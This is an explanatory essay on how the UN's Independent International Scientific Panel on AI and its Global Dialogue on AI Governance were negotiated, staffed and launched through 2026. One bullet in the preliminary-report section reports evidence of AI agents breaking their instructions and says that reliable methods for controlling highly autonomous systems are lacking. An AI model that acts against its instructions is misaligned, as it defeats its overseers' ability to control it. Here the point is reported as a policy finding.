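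Guterres left the hardest questions to the negotiators: who would run the tests, whether companies would have to hand over their models, and what would happen to a model that failed. A framework could rely on national testing institutes that follow common methods, so it would not necessarily need the agency Artigas opposed. Guterres steps down at the end of December, allAfrica (2026) reports, about eleven months before his own deadline for the negotiations.

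## What did governments create, and what have the two bodies done?

Governments created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue and did much less about the other five recommendations. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, they agreed to set up the two bodies, and they settled the details in August 2025. Both bodies started work in 2026.

The General Assembly adopted the Compact, which contained only some of the Advisory Body's ideas. Artigas's speaker biography for the South Summit conference wrongly states that the Assembly adopted the 2024 report.

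### What became of the other five recommendations

- The fund is still a proposal. In the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI training and computing power in poorer countries. When the Dialogue was launched in September 2025, Guterres said that he had submitted a report on the options and would soon begin consultations on a Global Fund for AI Capacity Development.
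- Governments did not create a standards exchange. They called on standards organisations to work together on compatible AI standards.
- Instead of a data framework for AI, they asked an existing UN commission to set up a working group on data governance in general.
- They chose to use existing UN and other programmes for capacity-building rather than a new network.
- The UN has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, with a wider remit than the AI office the Advisory Body wanted. It coordinates the Panel's secretariat with staff from two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO.

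Governments committed no money to the fund in the Compact. The two proposals they accepted most fully were cheap and bound nobody.

### The 2025 negotiations

In November 2024 the President of the General Assembly asked the UN ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan, to lead the talks on how the two bodies would work. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, credits the eventual consensus to the two ambassadors rather than to Artigas, who had left the Spanish government almost a year before the talks began. Her biography describes her as a continuing spokesperson on these matters, but her documented case for the two bodies dates mainly from 2023 and 2024.

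Governments disagreed most about who would control the Panel. Oweke explains that developing countries wanted a bigger role in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Iran wanted the selection of members "firmly under the authority of Member States", according to Rahimi-Midani's *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025). Governments compromised by having the Secretary-General draw up the list of members and the General Assembly appoint them.

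Rahimi-Midani also complains that negotiators invited civil society, academics and companies only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. The timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* supports him, listing two sessions for these groups, on 18 February and 2 April 2025, though they could also send written submissions for three weeks in February. Gómez and Chan revised their draft four times between 15 May and 17 July, so these groups had no scheduled meeting where they could respond to the revisions.

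The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The EU welcomed it and stressed two priorities it had pushed for, the Panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to more than governments. The Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, said its "considerable flexibility" in the talks did not mean it had given up on capacity-building.

The United States did not object when the General Assembly adopted the AI text. That same morning, it forced a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It was evidently willing to object alone, so its silence on AI probably meant that it could accept the text at the time, though it objected openly six months later.

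### What the 2025 resolution changed

The UN General Assembly's four-page resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), keeps the basic design from the 2024 report but provides for fewer publications and meetings.

| | 2024 report | 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 30 to 50 | 40 |
| Term | Three to five years at first | Three years |
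| Selection | Government nominations and self-nominations | Open call; the Secretary-General recommends, the Assembly appoints |
| Publications | Annual report, quarterly digests, occasional reports on new risks | Annual report, plus thematic briefs if the Panel wants them |
| Dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Support | A dedicated AI office | Existing UN staff and budgets, plus donations |

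The Secretary-General had to weigh expertise, discipline, region and gender, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. He could pick at most two people from any one country or employer, and no UN staff. Rahimi-Midani worries that the limit of two could exclude some of the best experts. This is possible, but other governments would have found it hard to see a panel with ten Americans as theirs too.

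Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. The rule does not bar anyone with a conflict from serving, so it is much weaker than the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's proposal to keep people with direct industry ties off the expert committee. The resolution requires donations to be public, but it does not require the UN to publish the disclosures.

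The Assembly provided no new money for either body. It encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute, for example by covering travel for people from developing countries. A technology company could therefore help fund the panel that assesses its products, as long as the donation is public.

The Assembly restricted both bodies to non-military AI. The Advisory Body had complained that existing initiatives neglected the use of AI in armed conflict, and the two new institutions cannot fill that gap. The Panel's experts decided that their mandate excludes military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technology. This boundary is awkward in practice, because they can assess whether AI would help a terrorist make a pathogen but apparently not whether it would help an army make one.

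The Panel has no right to see company data. Its job is to analyse "existing research", as the Advisory Body had proposed, so the negotiations did not fix the weakness in Artigas's argument about transparency.

Governments weakened the Dialogue by leaving out a topic the Advisory Body had wanted, the voluntary sharing of information about serious AI incidents. The seven topics listed in the resolution include safe AI, compatible national rules, human rights and open-source models. Governments also strengthened the Dialogue by giving it something to negotiate, which the Advisory Body's forum would not have had. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue in 2027 have to consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These understandings will feed into a review of the Compact.

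Under its founding text, the Dialogue is annual, but the Assembly chose venues only for 2026 and 2027. The Assembly can reconsider both bodies at the Compact's review, in the session that opens in September 2027. Participants at a July 2026 discussion hosted by Brookings said the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more, which is a little narrower than the mandate in the text.

### The vote on the Panel's members

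Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied to join the Panel, about 65 for each seat. The General Assembly appointed Guterres's 40 choices on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, after the United States demanded a recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote, though this doesn't mean they were opposed.

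The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technology. The Panel cannot regulate anything and may not even recommend policies, so this description of it is wrong. A more reasonable worry is that governments will later use its findings to justify international rules, which is more or less what its supporters hope. Two Americans still sit on the Panel, as do two Chinese and two Germans.

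Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The United Kingdom asked the new members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, and China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" in their work.

### The preliminary report

The members met online on 3 March and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. They had four months to produce something for the Geneva session. Guterres said in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* that "like AI itself, this Panel is in a race against time".

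The panel's members split into seven working groups and met in person in Madrid in April. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that most members had two or three meetings a week, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). That is a lot for people with other jobs. He also asked governments to pay for more in-person meetings, saying that meeting in person had made a big difference to the drafting.

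The Panel published its findings on 1 July as a preliminary report and promised the first full one for 2027. Some of the main findings in the United Nations report are:

- AI is improving faster than people can measure it. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026.
- Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not exist, and there is growing evidence of AI agents breaking their instructions.
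- Companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. This fits Artigas's claim in Santander that the public share of AI development was barely 10 per cent.
- The effect on jobs is unclear. Employment fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect.
- AI works badly in most languages. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".
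- Governments and companies use more than 40 types of AI governance instrument but rarely measure whether they work.

The experts also repeated a figure from the UN's trade and development agency, that 118 countries take no part in major AI governance discussions. Artigas used the same figure in 2024. Neither she nor the experts mentioned that it leaves out the UN's own work.

All 40 members had to broadly agree on the report, and Ressa warned governments that this requirement makes a text more moderate. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The absence of a danger from the report is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small. The warnings it does include are harder to dismiss because scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran all put their names to it.

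Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the Panel has not shown how it secures its independence. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. This partly answers the objection, but these rules mostly protect members from the UN and from governments. Some members come from the private sector, and the UN need not publish the disclosures that readers would need to judge whether this affected a passage about AI companies. Publishing the disclosures would be easy and would answer much of the criticism.

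The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, considers the whole Panel redundant because UNESCO and the ITU already do the same work. This objection is less convincing because, although both agencies work on AI, the Panel's experts describe it as the only permanent UN body with a mandate to assess the science regularly. Both agencies also help to staff the Panel.

### Can an annual report keep up?

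The Panel's experts say progress is accelerating in some areas. They cite a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete. Suppose the doubling time falls slightly below that range, to 3.6 months.

At that rate, the length of the tasks doubles every 3.6 months, so it grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three months, 3.2 in six months and 10 in a year. If one annual report describes systems that can do a 10-hour task, the systems available when the next report comes out will be able to do a 100-hour task.

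Drafting makes the delay worse. If the experts stop collecting evidence two months before they publish, governments' latest evidence from the Panel will be 14 months old just before the next annual report appears. In those 14 months, the tasks that AI systems can complete will have become about 15 times longer. With quarterly briefs on the same drafting schedule, the evidence would never be more than five months old, and the tasks would have become at most about 2.6 times longer.

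Thematic briefs could close most of this gap, but only if the Panel writes them often and covers what the most advanced systems can do. The resolution sets no minimum number of briefs. The topics the experts have named so far include the environment, child safety, governance instruments, space and financial markets, and none of these is a regular update on the capabilities of those systems. The quarterly digests in the 2024 report would not have helped much either, because they were supposed to cover uses of AI for development.

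The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a faster procedure in 2025. Each working group would publish reports twice a year, plus extra ones on urgent topics. It would release them as preliminary drafts as soon as its own members had approved them, and the full expert committee would check them afterwards. The Panel could do something similar without a new resolution, since the Assembly already lets it form working groups and issue briefs. However, the drafts would lack some of the authority that comes from 40 people agreeing.

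Some of what the Panel studies changes more slowly. An annual report is frequent enough for questions such as which languages AI serves badly or who owns the computing power. Research on how AI affects employment or children is slow, so if the Panel published briefs more often, it would mostly be reporting that the studies were unfinished.

### The Geneva session and its outcome

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, counted more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other published figures range from 2,200 to 4,200, perhaps because some include people who registered but did not attend.

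By the co-chairs' figures, about 30 UN members did not attend. Even if all of them were among Artigas's 118 countries, nearly 90 of the 118 attended. The United States also attended, despite its vote in February, but sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

Consultations before the session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments disagreed about human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law, but the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights in their statements, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). *Dialogue as Governance* presents access to technology as the subject on which the Dialogue could most plausibly produce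 commitments.

The session did not produce an agreement, and the resolution had not called for one. On 8 September the co-chairs published an 18-page summary that identified four areas of "emerging convergence". Few governments would have disputed two of these before the meeting. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, one was that countries need the capacity to use and govern AI, not just access to it, and the other was that gaps in computing power, data and skills persist.

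The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that child protection stood out among the recurring themes. It may be easier to start there than with access to technology, because G7 leaders had already called for similar protections in June and a government can adopt them without paying for another country's data centres.

Some participants in the Brookings discussion saw the session as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), civil society groups and others who met in Geneva straight after the session wanted to know how the organisers had chosen the agenda, and asked for more than symbolic participation. The complaint is much the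 same as the one about the 2025 negotiations, although this time outsiders were able to attend.

The Dialogue also has a competitor, the Chinese-initiated World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai later in July. No Western country and few African ones joined, but China can offer members technology and training, which the Dialogue cannot.

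The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, took up the role on 16 October 2026, leaving less than seven months to prepare. They have to find common understandings that the United States will not block. In February, the United States called the whole forum an overreach.
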